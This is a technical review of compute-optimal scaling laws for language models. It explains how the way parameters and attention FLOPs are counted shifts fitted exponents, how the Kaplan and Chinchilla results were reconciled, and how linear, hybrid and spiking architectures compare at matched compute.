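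Random errors that differ from model to model mainly widen the intervals. The interval for the ratio became about ten times wider, α drifted down, and the ratio drifted up.

The third distortion replaces N with a quantity proportional to N^s, which stretches or compresses the whole range of model sizes. If s is above one, small models look smaller than they are and large models look larger. The fitted exponent becomes α/s, because raising N^s to the power −α/s gives back N^(−α), and the refits followed this rule almost perfectly. Even a modest s affects extrapolation: at s = 1.1, α falls from about 0.35 to 0.32, and with β at 0.366 the best ratio of tokens to parameters drops by about 16 percent for each tenfold increase in compute.

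Shifting every model's parameter count by the same amount had the most instructive effect, since researchers who differ on whether to count an embedding table introduce roughly this kind of error. Schaeffer and colleagues tried shifts of up to about 40 million parameters in either direction. From the largest subtraction to the largest addition, α rose from 0.199 to 0.481 and the floor E rose from 1.565 to 1.897, while B and β showed no trend.

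The reason is that a constant bends the power law. On logarithmic axes, the slope of A × (N + c)^(−α) is

−α × N/(N + c)

With c at 40 million, the fraction N/(N + c) is 0.58 for a model of 54 million parameters and almost 1 for a model of 16 billion. The true slope is the same at both sizes, so no single α fits both, and the fitted value is too high. Subtracting a constant instead of adding one makes the fitted value too low.

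This greatly changes the best split between tokens and parameters. With β at 0.366, an α of 0.199 gives a = 0.65, and the best ratio of tokens to parameters halves with every tenfold increase in compute. An α of 0.481 gives a = 0.43, and the ratio grows by 37 percent each time. These cases are extreme, though, because the smallest model in the recovered data has about 54 million parameters by the standard formula, and subtracting 40 million removes almost three quarters of them.

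A real embedding table has a milder effect because it grows with the width. In the recovered runs, it holds about a third of the smallest model's parameters and 1 percent of the largest model's. If Hoffmann and colleagues had left it out of N, the sizes would have stretched with s between 1.02 and 1.07, depending on how much the small models influence the fit. That would lower α from 0.348 to between 0.33 and 0.34 and raise a from 0.513 to between 0.52 and 0.53, a shift of at most about one standard error.

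In small models, the choice of which parameters to count can change the fitted exponent a considerably. In *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models*, the vocabulary matrices hold up to two thirds of the parameters. For one set of runs, a was 0.56 with total parameters, 0.62 with only the weights used in matrix products, and 0.75 with non-embedding parameters. Retraining four of the models from different random initializations changed a by less than 0.01.

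## Why did Kaplan and Chinchilla disagree, and how much of it was counting?

Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows with training compute C as C^0.73, while Hoffmann and colleagues found C^0.50. For a hundredfold increase in compute, the first exponent makes the best model 29 times larger and the second makes it 10 times larger. Both groups trained ordinary transformers on large text collections, so most of the difference probably comes from how they trained or measured the models.

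### The learning-rate explanation

In nearly all of Kaplan and colleagues' runs, the learning rate warmed up for 3,000 steps and then fell to zero along a cosine curve ending at step 250,000. At 524,288 tokens per step, that is 131 billion tokens. For shorter training lengths, they used the losses from partway through these runs.

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the disagreement on this practice, because losses taken partway through a long schedule make short runs look worse than they are. Short runs are most common at small compute budgets, so the estimated best split between model size and tokens shifts towards more tokens at those budgets. The estimated optimal number of tokens then grows too slowly with compute, and the exponent for model size comes out too high. They also attributed the disagreement to the smaller size of the 2020 models.

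Hoffmann et al.'s evidence was their experiment with stretched cosine curves, which showed that a mismatched learning-rate schedule raises the loss. They didn't refit the exponent with mismatched schedules, so they didn't show that the mismatch changes the best split of a compute budget between parameters and tokens. If a bad schedule raises the loss equally for every split, the best split stays the same.

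Kaplan and colleagues had also tested learning-rate schedules, on a model with 3 million parameters. They found that the choice hardly mattered as long as the schedule had a warmup and a final decay. The differences in loss were no larger than the variation between repeated runs, about 0.05 nats. However, they noted as a caveat that short runs might tolerate a higher learning rate, which they had not tried.

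### What happens when the embedding table is left out

Kaplan and colleagues measured model size in non-embedding parameters because this gave cleaner trends. When they plotted loss against total parameters, models with different numbers of layers fell on different curves, but the curves merged when they left out the embedding parameters. Those models had trained almost to convergence, where compute is not a constraint. Kaplan and colleagues then kept the same definition of size when they asked how to divide a compute budget, where it causes problems.

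Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, worked out what the Chinchilla study would have found if it had counted only non-embedding parameters and compute. They rewrote its fitted loss surface, which uses total parameters, in terms of those two quantities.

Let M be the non-embedding parameters and r the ratio of width to layers, d/L. If r stays fixed as models grow, the blocks have

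M = 12Ld² = (12/r) × d³

weights, while the embedding table has only V × d. The width is therefore proportional to the cube root of M, and so is the table. Total size is

N = M + k × M^(1/3), where k = V × (r/12)^(1/3).

Pearce and Song checked this form against the model shapes listed in the Chinchilla paper. They left the exponent of the second term free and got 0.34, close to one third. The fitted k was 47,491, which corresponds to a width about 39 times the number of layers. With this k, the embedding table has more parameters than all the blocks together in any model with fewer than about 10 million non-embedding parameters.

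By the non-embedding count, compute is 6MD, so with a fixed budget one percent more M costs one percent of the tokens. But it raises the total size N by only s percent, where

s = (M + k × M^(1/3)/3) / (M + k × M^(1/3)).

For large models s is close to one, and for very small ones it is one third. The condition for the best split becomes

s × α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β.

In very small models, N is approximately k × M^(1/3), so the size penalty on the left falls only as M^(−α/3). The two sides stay equal if D grows as M^(α/(3β)). Compute, 6MD, then grows as M^(1+α/(3β)), and inverting this gives

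M_opt ∝ C^(β/(β+α/3)).

If α equals β, the exponent is 0.75 when N counts only the blocks, whereas the same surface gives 0.50 when N includes everything. Making the blocks of a very small model ten times larger makes the whole model only 2.2 times larger, so the size penalty barely falls and few extra tokens are needed to match it. Nearly all the additional compute, as measured by the blocks-only count, therefore goes into larger blocks.

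Between the two extremes the exponent is higher still. As the blocks overtake the embedding table, s rises from one third towards one, so each extra percent of M buys more total size than it did at the previous scale. This favours the blocks even more. The relation between M and C is then not a power law, but Pearce and Song derived the slope it has at each point. These are values of their formula with the constants from the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues:

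| Non-embedding parameters | Embedding table's share of total | Local exponent a |
|---|---|---|
| 10 thousand | 99% | 0.78 |
| 100 thousand | 96% | 0.83 |
| 1 million | 83% | 0.96 |
| 10 million | 51% | 0.85 |
| 100 million | 18% | 0.61 |
| 1 billion | 5% | 0.54 |
| 10 billion | 1% | 0.52 |

The exponent peaks at about 0.98 near 2 million parameters. The models in the 2020 study ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion non-embedding parameters, which covers both sides of the peak, so a single power law fitted to them gives a kind of average exponent. To estimate that average, Pearce and Song simulated training curves for 20 model sizes over the same range and fitted the lower envelope, as in Approach 1. They got a = 0.78 with the refitted constants and 0.74 with Hoffmann and colleagues' published constants. Both are close to Kaplan and colleagues' 0.73.

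The simulation uses Chinchilla's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. With the 50,257 tokens and 1,024 learned position vectors of the earlier study, k would be about 77,000, and the embedding table would have more parameters than the blocks until the blocks reached about 21 million, instead of 10 million. The simulation also applies the loss surface to models with fewer than half a million total parameters, over a hundred times smaller than any in the fit. For a model with 10,000 non-embedding parameters, the formula puts the best split at about 600 tokens per total parameter. *Skaling* found some of the largest errors in this type of formula for small models with a lot of data. The direction of the effect is certain because it follows from the cube root, but the second decimal of 0.78 is unreliable.

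### Tests on very small models

Pearce and Song also trained five transformers with 0.8 to 4.6 million total parameters on BookCorpus, a collection of books, with a context of only 16 tokens. Each model processed 262 or 524 million tokens. They fitted the runs with both counts, then repeated the fit for total parameters with different learning-rate schedules.

| Count | Learning rate | a |
|---|---|---|
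| Non-embedding | Best constant rate for each model | 0.74 |
| Total | Best constant rate for each model | 0.49 |
| Total | Same constant rate for all models | 0.58 |
| Total | Best rate, one cosine decay per model, as in Kaplan and colleagues | 0.46 |
| Total | Best rate, six run lengths per model, each with its own decay, as in Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.49 |

Changing the count moved the exponent by 0.25. Switching from the 2020 schedule to the Chinchilla schedule raised it by 0.03, but Hoffmann and colleagues' explanation predicts a fall. A shift that small between fits to five tiny models could easily be noise. The smallest model must be about 16 numbers wide, and almost all its weights are in the embedding table. This experiment is therefore a good test of the small-model limit, where the formula predicts about 0.75, but its results are unlikely to carry over to models of ordinary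 size.

Counting explains only part of a second disagreement, over how fast the loss falls with training compute C. Kaplan and colleagues found that it falls as C^(−0.057), while the Chinchilla surface gives C^(−0.155) with the published constants and C^(−0.178) with the refitted ones. Most of the difference comes from which loss is fitted, not from embeddings. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), which surveys published exponents, notes that Chinchilla's applies to the reducible loss and Kaplan's to the whole loss. When Pearce and Song fitted a power law without a floor to their simulated curves, using non-embedding compute, they got exponents of −0.066 and −0.069. They recommend that future studies report total parameters and include a floor.

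### One set of runs, three exponents

In *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (October 2026), Saunders, Ren and He measured the effect of how FLOPs are counted in larger models. Their pulse-based models, meant to save energy on specialised chips, build on RWKV, which replaces attention with a running summary of the earlier text. RWKV has no key-query products, so six FLOPs per matrix weight per token is close to the full training compute.

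They trained seven sizes of model, with 58 million to 1.04 billion total parameters, on FineWeb-EDU, a collection of educational web pages. There were four compute budgets from 3 × 10^17 to 10^19 FLOPs and 19 runs in all. Fitting parabolas to the IsoFLOP curves gave these exponents:

| What N includes | Formula | a, parabolas | a, fitted surface | Growth of the best model over the four budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
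| Blocks | 13Ld² | 0.748 | 0.745 | 14-fold |
| Blocks and output head | 13Ld² + Vd | 0.624 | 0.644 | 9-fold |
| Blocks, output head and embedding table | 13Ld² + 2Vd | 0.556 | 0.595 | 7-fold |

The last column follows from the parabola exponents and the 33-fold range of compute. All three rows describe the same runs and losses. Saunders and colleagues set the compute budgets once, using the middle count, and changed only the N on the horizontal axis. Pearce and Song changed N and C together, so the tests differ, but the exponents cover almost the same range.

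Saunders and colleagues conclude that their exponent is close to Chinchilla's because they take the total parameter count, which gives 0.556, as their main result. The comparison is not quite like for like, because the parameter counts in the Chinchilla paper include one vocabulary matrix and the spiking models have two. Counting one, as Chinchilla does, gives 0.624. That exponent stays between 0.605 and 0.674, clearly above one half, when any one of the four budgets is dropped. The spiking models may scale differently from transformers, but incomplete tuning is another possible reason, since Saunders and colleagues adjusted the learning rate to the model's width and used a single batch size.

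They also trained two non-spiking baselines on the same data, with the learning rate tuned separately for each design. The lowest losses, in nats, were:

| Compute budget (FLOPs) | Transformer | RWKV without spikes | Spiking RWKV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^17 | 3.195 | 3.363 | 3.701 |
| 1 × 10^18 | 3.012 | 3.177 | 3.482 |
| 3 × 10^18 | 2.878 | 3.030 | 3.296 |
| 1 × 10^19 | 2.671 | 2.835 | 3.061 |

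Replacing the transformer with RWKV raises the loss by 0.15 to 0.17 nats at every budget. Adding spikes raises it further, by an amount that falls from 0.34 to 0.23 nats as compute grows. Saunders and colleagues give no growth exponents for the baselines, so it's not known whether the transformer's exponent would shift as much if FLOPs were counted differently.

The four budgets are all small, and the exponent depends heavily on how many of them enter the fit. The exponent for total parameters is 0.454 with two budgets, 0.537 with three, and 0.556 with four. The experiments use one dataset and only one run per baseline model. The width-to-layers ratio, which the cube-root argument assumes is fixed, rises from 38 to 53 as the models grow. One further run, at 10^20 FLOPs with 2.44 billion parameters, reached a loss of 2.76 against a predicted 2.74. This supports the loss trend but can't confirm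 the exponent for model size, because there was only one size at that budget.

The published ratios of tokens to parameters, 4.9 at the smallest budget and 3.5 at the largest, are also somewhat low. They use token numbers calculated by dividing compute by six times the total parameter count, but the number of tokens in each run was calculated from the middle count. Runs at the best sizes processed about 6.7 and 3.8 tokens per total parameter.

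### Correcting the 2020 set-up step by step

The recounts show that counting can produce an exponent near 0.73, but not that it was the only error in Kaplan's 2020 analysis. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian and colleagues investigated this with more than 900 training runs. They first reproduced the original result, then removed suspected errors one at a time.

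The exponent in the 2020 study was 0.88 before a correction for batch size lowered it to 0.73. Kaplan and colleagues used batches of 524,288 tokens for almost every run. This is wastefully large for small models, because a batch beyond a certain size adds compute without making the training step much better. They estimated that size from the loss and reduced the compute of each run accordingly. Their formula divides compute by about 6.6 for a run that ends at a loss of 5, and by about 1.5 for one that ends at 3. Because the correction reduces small amounts of compute by a larger factor than large ones, the same growth in model size is spread over a wider range of compute, and the exponent falls.

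Porian and colleagues trained 16 model sizes, from 5 to 901 million parameters, at budgets from 1.25 × 10^16 to 2.56 × 10^19 FLOPs. Their models have separate embedding tables and output heads, and N counts the head but not the embedding table. They used RefinedWeb, a set of filtered web pages, and OpenWebText2, which resembles the text in the 2020 study. They estimated the best size at each budget from IsoFLOP curves, using a flexible interpolation instead of parabolas.

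| Set-up | a, RefinedWeb | a, OpenWebText2 | Best tokens per parameter, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of the 2020 study | 0.835 | 0.864 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Output head counted | 0.706 | 0.699 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorter warmup | 0.602 | 0.603 | 7 to 50 |
| Cosine decay matched to each run | 0.571 | 0.574 | 10 to 39 |
| Tuned optimiser, constant learning rate | 0.497 | 0.518 | 14 to 16 |

**The output head.** Leaving it out changes the FLOP count by very different amounts at different sizes:

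| Layers and width | Parameters with the head | Parameters without it | Undercount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 96 | 5.2 million | 0.3 million | 94% |
| 8 and 288 | 22.5 million | 8.0 million | 65% |
| 15 and 640 | 108.5 million | 76.2 million | 30% |
| 23 and 1,024 | 347.1 million | 295.4 million | 15% |
| 30 and 1,504 | 901.7 million | 825.9 million | 8% |

The undercount shrinks steadily as models grow, so it distorts the fitted law much as subtracting a constant from every parameter count did for Schaeffer and colleagues. Counting the head lowered a by 0.13 on RefinedWeb and 0.17 on OpenWebText2, using the same training runs.

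The 3,000-step warmup lasted 1.57 billion tokens. With a well-tuned set-up, the smallest compute budget is enough to train a model of about 12 million parameters on roughly 180 million tokens, only a ninth of that warmup. Small models therefore had to train on far more tokens than they needed just to finish the warmup. After that they needed few more, so the best token count hardly grew with compute, and almost all the growth went into model size. This fits the 2020 results, in which Kaplan and colleagues found that the best number of steps grew only as C^0.03. They took this near-constancy to be a property of efficient training.

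Porian and colleagues replaced the fixed warmup with one that lasts as many tokens as the model has parameters. They tested this choice on a model with 108 million parameters. Warmups between a quarter of that length and eight times that length gave losses within about 0.02 nats of the best, while a warmup sixteen times as long was clearly worse. The new warmup lowered a by another 0.10.

Changing the learning-rate decay tests Hoffmann and colleagues' explanation directly. At these budgets the best runs never exceeded 10 billion tokens, and over that span the 131-billion-token cosine curve lowers the learning rate by less than 1.5 percent. The 2020 runs thus had almost no decay at the points that determine the exponent. Giving every run its own full decay lowered a by only 0.03. The last step in the table uses a constant learning rate again and still gives 0.497, so the Chinchilla exponent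 does not depend on decay.

Learning-rate decay lowers the loss, and by more at larger budgets, as Hoffmann and colleagues had said. But it lowers the loss by similar amounts however a budget is split between parameters and tokens, so the best split barely moves. Their claim about schedules could be read to include the warmup, which did matter, but the experiment they offered as evidence varied only the decay, and later papers took them to mean the decay. Schedules can still matter in some settings, since a final decay to zero raised the Approach 1 exponent in the Gemstones experiments.

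**The optimiser settings.** With batches of half a million tokens, the best small models trained for only a few hundred steps. Porian and colleagues did 642 more small training runs to find the best batch size and learning rate for each model size. The best batch rose from about 41,000 tokens for the smallest model to 1.3 million for the largest, and the best learning rate fell from 0.013 to 0.0024. They also had to adjust β₂, the AdamW setting that controls how many past steps the optimiser effectively averages over when it estimates gradient size. Small batches give noisy gradients, and averaging over more steps smooths the estimate. With these settings, they extrapolated to Chinchilla's compute budget and predicted a best model size within 15 percent of Chinchilla's actual size, although the largest budget in their fit was about 23,000 times smaller.

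The tuning runs in this last step all used 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that Chinchilla recommends, so the settings might favour models trained at that ratio. To check this, Porian and colleagues used their tuning runs to estimate the losses that perfect settings would give at other ratios. Using these losses changed the exponent by less than 0.032 and moved it away from the 2020 value.

Another proposed cause is the choice of text. DeepSeek found a higher exponent on OpenWebText2, 0.578, and attributed it to cleaner data. Porian and colleagues got 0.518 on the same dataset and suspect that DeepSeek's models, which had a larger compute budget, went through it several times.

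### How much of the gap was counting

The two 2024 studies agree that counting was the largest single cause. Pearce and Song attribute most of the gap to it, while Porian and colleagues attribute only part of the gap to it.

The two explanations differ partly because they start from different numbers. Pearce and Song tried to explain 0.73, Kaplan's exponent after the correction for batch size, while Porian and colleagues started from the uncorrected 0.88. In the latter's experiments on RefinedWeb, the exponent fell by 0.338 from the reproduction of Kaplan's result to the final set-up. Leaving aside the cosine decay step, which the final set-up dropped, counting the output head accounts for 38 percent of the fall, and the warmup and the tuning for about 31 percent each. On OpenWebText2 the head's share is 48 percent. These shares depend on the order of the corrections, because each effect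 was measured in runs that still contained the errors not yet removed.

To match the adjusted exponent of 0.73, Porian and colleagues kept the tuned batch sizes and learning rates but restored the long warmup and again left the head out of the count, which gave 0.717. Kaplan and colleagues' correction for batch size therefore worked roughly as intended, and the remaining gap between 0.73 and 0.50 comes from the head and the warmup together. The same two errors explain why Henighan and colleagues also got about 0.73 in their 2020 study of images, video and other data. According to Porian and colleagues, that study used the same count and a long warmup, with tuned settings for its smaller models, so it was not an independent confirmation.

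It is less clear how much of the remaining gap comes from the head and how much from the warmup. The best models in the runs by Porian and colleagues had roughly 3 million to 500 million non-embedding parameters. Over that range, the formula from Pearce and Song gives an average exponent of about 0.70, or 0.76 with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, so counting alone could produce all of the 0.73. But in the runs themselves, correcting the count lowered the exponent by 0.13 to 0.17, and shortening the warmup lowered it by a further 0.10. Either the warmup matters little once the other settings are right, or the Chinchilla surface exaggerates the effect of the count in small models. Tuned runs with a short warmup and only the head left out of the count would decide between these, but neither paper includes them. Counting seems to explain at least half of the gap between 0.73 and 0.50, while the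 mismatched decay proposed by Hoffmann and colleagues seems to explain little of it.

Each of these errors shrinks with scale. At Chinchilla's size, the output head takes 0.4 percent of the FLOPs, and a warmup of 1.57 billion tokens would be about 0.1 percent of the run. The 2020 exponent went wrong because Kaplan and colleagues fitted it on small models, where these effects were large, and others then used it to choose models more than a hundred times bigger.

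Researchers who compare architectures by their scaling laws now try to rule out such effects first. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) tuned a separate compute-optimal recipe for every design they tested, on the grounds that badly scaled settings lead to a worse scaling law. They found that adding layers during training makes the loss fall faster with compute, and suggest that earlier studies may have missed this by not adjusting the settings for each architecture.

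## When does the attention term change a comparison?

The 6ND rule leaves out the attention term, which costs 12Sd FLOPs per training token in each block. The weights of a standard block cost 72d², so the rule omits

12Sd / 72d² = S/(6d)

of the block cost. The number of layers and the number of attention heads cancel out. The table gives the ratio for four widths and five context lengths, in percent.

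| Width | 1,024 tokens | 2,048 | 8,192 | 32,768 | 131,072 | Crossover, S = 6d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 22 | 44 | 178 | 711 | 2,844 | 4,608 tokens |
| 2,048 | 8 | 17 | 67 | 267 | 1,067 | 12,288 |
| 4,096 | 4 | 8 | 33 | 133 | 533 | 24,576 |
| 8,192 | 2 | 4 | 17 | 67 | 267 | 49,152 |

At the crossover, the attention term uses as many FLOPs as all the weights in the blocks. For a model as wide as Chinchilla (width 8,192), the crossover is at a sequence length of about 49,000 tokens. If the software skips the masked half of the attention matrix, every percentage halves and every crossover doubles, to about 98,000 tokens at Chinchilla's width. For blocks with 16d² weights, the ratio of attention FLOPs to weight FLOPs is S/(8d), which also raises the crossover.

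### Windows and selected tokens

Many models limit how far back a token can attend. In a layer with a sliding window, each token attends only to the last W tokens, so W replaces S in that layer's formula. The model's attention term is then 12d times the sum of its layers' effective context lengths.

*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li et al., 2026) describes such a design in Olmo 3, an open transformer from the Allen Institute for AI. Three out of four layers use a sliding window, which is 4,096 tokens in the paper's example. With a context of 32,768 tokens, the average effective length is (3 × 4,096 + 32,768)/4 = 11,264. At width 4,096, this reduces the attention term from 133 to 46 percent of the block cost.

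An attention window saves less when the software already skips masked scores. Under full attention, each token is then scored against only S/2 keys on average, while under a window each token after the first W is still scored against W keys. At a context of 8,192, the average is 4,096 keys with full attention and 3,072 with a window of 4,096. The window therefore saves a quarter of the work, compared with half when the software computes masked scores.

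Other methods choose which tokens to attend to. *CoWindow Attention* (2026) compares full attention with two such methods in models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. One lets each head attend to 1,408 tokens in the main training stage and 4,992 in a later stage with long texts. The other, MoBA, selects whole blocks of text and attends to 1,536 and 5,120 tokens in the same stages. The budgets differ because the researchers matched the FLOPs spent on the selected tokens, not the number of tokens. Their formula for training FLOPs also counts recomputing the key-query products in the backward pass, which raises the factor of 12 in the attention term to 14 when the heads' keys and values add up to the model's width.

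Choosing which tokens to attend to also takes FLOPs. A method that must compute every key-query score before it can choose saves only the weighted sums, which are half of the attention term. *MassAlloc Attention* (2026) therefore includes the FLOPs for computing scores and selecting tokens in the compute axis of its scaling plots. The matching rule in *CoWindow Attention* leaves out the selection FLOPs, but its plots use the model's total FLOPs.

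### From missing FLOPs to a difference in loss

State-space models, RWKV and linear attention update a fixed-size memory after each token instead of comparing each token with every earlier one, so their FLOPs per token do not grow with the context. The 6ND rule is therefore much more accurate for them than for a transformer, which biases any comparison between the two that uses it.

Suppose a researcher trains a transformer and a linear-attention model of width 768 with a context of 2,048 tokens and gives both the same 6ND budget, with N counting only the blocks. The transformer actually uses 44 percent more FLOPs than its label shows. Under the refitted Chinchilla surface, the reducible loss falls as C^(−0.178), so at a truly equal budget the transformer's reducible loss would be higher by a factor of

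1.44^0.178 = 1.07

or about 7 percent. For a model of this size trained on 20 tokens per parameter, that is roughly 0.1 nats.

The error is smaller under other counts. If N includes the output head of a 12-layer model with GPT-2's vocabulary, attention adds 30 percent to the counted FLOPs, and the loss error is 5 percent. If the software skips the masked half of attention and N counts only the blocks, the loss error is 4 percent. A large error in FLOPs becomes a much smaller error in loss because the exponent is so small. Even at the crossover, where the rule misses half of the compute in the blocks, the transformer's reducible loss would rise by only 13 percent.

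The error from leaving out the attention term shrinks as models get wider, so it distorts the trend. At 2,048 tokens of context, it falls from 7 percent of the reducible loss at width 768 to 0.7 percent at width 8,192. A rival design that is always 5 percent behind the transformer would therefore seem to be catching up. The opposite mistake, counting the full attention matrix when the software skips half of it, overstates the transformer's compute and makes its rivals look better by comparison.

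### How much the rule omits in the spiking-model study

The transformer baseline in *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* is a practical example because the study set its compute budgets with 6ND and used a context of 1,024 tokens. The table assumes that the transformer had the same widths and number of layers as the spiking models, and standard blocks with 12d² weights.

| Width and layers | Attention relative to block weights, S/(6d) | Share of the transformer's total FLOPs that 6ND omits |
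|---|---|---|
| 384, 10 | 44% | 17.5% |
| 512, 12 | 33% | 16.5% |
| 640, 14 | 27% | 15.4% |
| 768, 18 | 22% | 14.6% |
| 1,024, 20 | 17% | 12.2% |
| 1,280, 24 | 13% | 10.5% |
| 1,536, 29 | 11% | 9.2% |

The last column is lower than the middle one because the total includes the attention term and the output head, which is a large part of these small models.

The transformer's loss was 0.15 to 0.17 nats lower than that of the RWKV model without spikes. Judging from the transformer's losses at the four budgets, the uncounted attention compute lowered its loss by 0.02 to 0.03 nats. At equal FLOPs, the gap would be about 0.13 to 0.15 nats. Leaving out the attention term therefore explains at most a sixth of the transformer's lead, and less if the software skipped the masked scores.

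### Linear models against a transformer at 8,192 tokens

With longer contexts, how FLOPs are counted can decide which design looks better. In *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2024) compared a LLaMA-type transformer with three designs whose compute grows only linearly with text length. TNL and cosFormer2 use linear attention, and HGRN2 is a recurrent network. They trained each design at six sizes from 70 million to 7 billion parameters on up to 300 billion tokens of English and Chinese text, with a context of 8,192 tokens.

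They derived a FLOP formula for each design. For the transformer, the main terms match the standard count with the full attention matrix. For HGRN2, they are 72Ld² × (1 + 1/(3H)) per token, where H is the number of attention heads, so the 1/(3H) term adds a few percent and does not depend on the context length. They left the vocabulary terms out of the fits because the scaling laws fitted better without them. The last column of the table adds back the output head.

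| Model size | Width | Transformer, 10^15 FLOPs per step | HGRN2, 10^15 FLOPs per step | Transformer relative to HGRN2 | The same with the output head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 512 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| 160 million | 768 | 5.6 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| 410 million | 1,024 | 18.0 | 8.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 1 billion | 1,536 | 40.4 | 22.0 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 3 billion | 2,560 | 99.6 | 66.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
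| 7 billion | 4,096 | 202.7 | 153.6 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The vocabulary has 100,280 tokens, so in the smallest model the output head uses 2.7 times as many FLOPs as the weights in the blocks. Leaving the head out of the count doubles the apparent reduction in FLOPs from linear attention at that size, but makes almost no difference at 7 billion parameters.

Shen and colleagues then fitted the lowest loss at each compute budget. The fits are 3.71 × C^(−0.080) for the transformer and 3.48 × C^(−0.075) for HGRN2. The unit of C appears to be about 10^20 FLOPs, judging from the accompanying model sizes and token counts. At C = 1, HGRN2's loss is 6 percent below the transformer's, and the other two designs lie between them.

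We can estimate from the fitted curves how much of that lead comes from the way FLOPs are counted. Counting fewer attention FLOPs for the transformer moves its curve to smaller budgets, by an amount that depends on the width of the best model. The entries show how far HGRN2's loss is below the transformer's.

| Attention term charged to the transformer | At 1 unit of compute | At 100 units |
|---|---|---|
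| Full matrix, as published | 6.2% lower | 4.2% lower |
| Half, if the software skips masked scores | 3.5% lower | 3.1% lower |
| None, as under 6ND | 0.6% higher | 1.8% lower |

Under the 6ND rule, the transformer would have been slightly ahead at the smaller budget. Under either of the other counts, HGRN2 is ahead at both budgets.

The attention term also affects a and b, the exponents for the best split of compute between N and D. They would sum to one if training took 6ND FLOPs, but they sum to 1.22 for the transformer and to between 1.09 and 1.12 for the linear designs. From the smallest transformer to the largest, the non-embedding parameters grow 316-fold, while the FLOPs per token grow only 124-fold because attention becomes a smaller part of the total. N times D therefore grows faster than compute, which accounts for about 0.12 of the transformer's excess over one. The linear designs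 don't have this effect but still exceed one by about 0.1, so the transformer's remaining 0.1 probably comes from the fits themselves.

Those fits have no floor for the loss, and Barkeshli and colleagues warn that omitting it can make exponents less than half as large as they should be. The values of 0.075 and 0.080 are therefore not comparable with the 0.178 for reducible loss. Shen and colleagues also used one learning rate and a batch of 4 million tokens for every model. That batch is far larger than the best ones Porian and colleagues found for small transformers, so these small models were probably badly tuned, which perhaps hurt some of the four designs more than others.

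Loss also barely reflects a model's ability to find details in a long text. At 7 billion parameters, all three linear designs had a lower perplexity than the transformer on Wikipedia text (13.5 to 14.1 against 15.2) and scored slightly higher on common-sense questions (58 to 59 percent against 57). But when the task was to find a sentence hidden in a long text, the transformer scored 59.7 and the linear designs scored between 20.5 and 30.8. A memory of fixed size has to discard details, while full attention uses its extra FLOPs to look back at every earlier token.

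### Hybrids at matched compute

Hybrid models keep full attention in a few layers to retain that ability and use a mechanism that needs less compute in the rest. In the most thorough recent comparison, Merrill and colleagues tested a transformer, a model built entirely from Gated DeltaNet layers, and a hybrid with three Gated DeltaNet layers for each attention layer. A Gated DeltaNet layer keeps a matrix of fixed size as its memory. For each token, it scales down the old contents and replaces what it had stored under the current key with the new value.

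The three designs share training data, optimiser settings and evaluation. Merrill and colleagues trained each design at seven sizes, from about 60 million to 1 billion parameters, with one long run per size. At five points in each run, from 10 to 160 tokens per parameter, they lowered the learning rate to zero to get a final loss, then raised it again and continued training. They fitted the Chinchilla surface to the resulting 35 losses for each design.

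The transformers and hybrids have matching widths and layer counts but different parameter counts. The largest transformer has 1.28 billion parameters and the largest hybrid has 1.48 billion, so a comparison at the same nominal size would favour the hybrid. The designs are therefore compared by compute, with an exact count for each. The attention count uses half the context because of the causal mask, so the term is 6Sd per layer in training. The Gated DeltaNet count is based on the algorithm used in training, which processes the text in chunks of 256 tokens.

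By these formulas, a linear layer can use more FLOPs than an attention layer. In the largest model, Gated DeltaNet uses as many FLOPs to maintain its memory as the attention products use at a context of 2,560 tokens. Outside the feed-forward part, the layer also has twice as many weights as an attention layer. Counting both, it uses more FLOPs than attention until the context reaches about 10,750 tokens. At shorter contexts, any gain has to come from a lower loss for the same number of FLOPs.

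However, Merrill and colleagues went back to C = 6ND for the losses at fixed budgets. The range in the last column is their 95 percent interval.

| Budget (FLOPs) | Transformer | Hybrid | Gated DeltaNet only | Hybrid minus transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 3.57 | 3.46 | 3.53 | −0.19 to −0.05 |
| 10^19 | 3.12 | 3.04 | 3.10 | −0.11 to −0.05 |
| 10^20 | 2.78 | 2.71 | 2.76 | −0.10 to −0.04 |
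| 10^21 | 2.51 | 2.46 | 2.49 | −0.11 to +0.01 |
| 10^22 | 2.31 | 2.27 | 2.27 | −0.14 to +0.06 |
| 10^23 | 2.15 | 2.12 | 2.10 | −0.17 to +0.11 |

At 10^20 FLOPs, the transformer would need about 1.7 times as much compute to match the hybrid. The largest runs used roughly 10^21 FLOPs, so the last two rows are extrapolations. Their intervals include zero.

The 6ND rule omits work in both the transformer and the hybrid, and the net bias depends on the context length. With 8,192 tokens, the transformer would have used about 11 percent more FLOPs than the hybrid at the same 6ND budget, in both the smallest and the largest models. With 2,048 tokens, the omissions cancel in the largest models, but the smallest hybrid would have used 11 percent more FLOPs than the smallest transformer. Under the fitted exponents, an 11 percent error in FLOPs changes the reducible loss by about 1 percent, or 0.01 nats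 at 10^20 FLOPs. The measured gap at that budget is 0.07 nats, so the hybrid still leads at either context length.

It is less certain that the hybrid's lead lasts at much larger budgets. With all five constants free, the intervals for the two designs overlap. When Merrill and colleagues fixed both exponents at 0.22, the hybrid's data constant B was clearly lower, at 83.7 against 94.9, which means it learns more from each token. But its loss floor was slightly higher, at 1.58 against 1.55, and with those constants the transformer would overtake it at around 10^24 FLOPs. This prediction is weak because the intervals for the floors also overlap.

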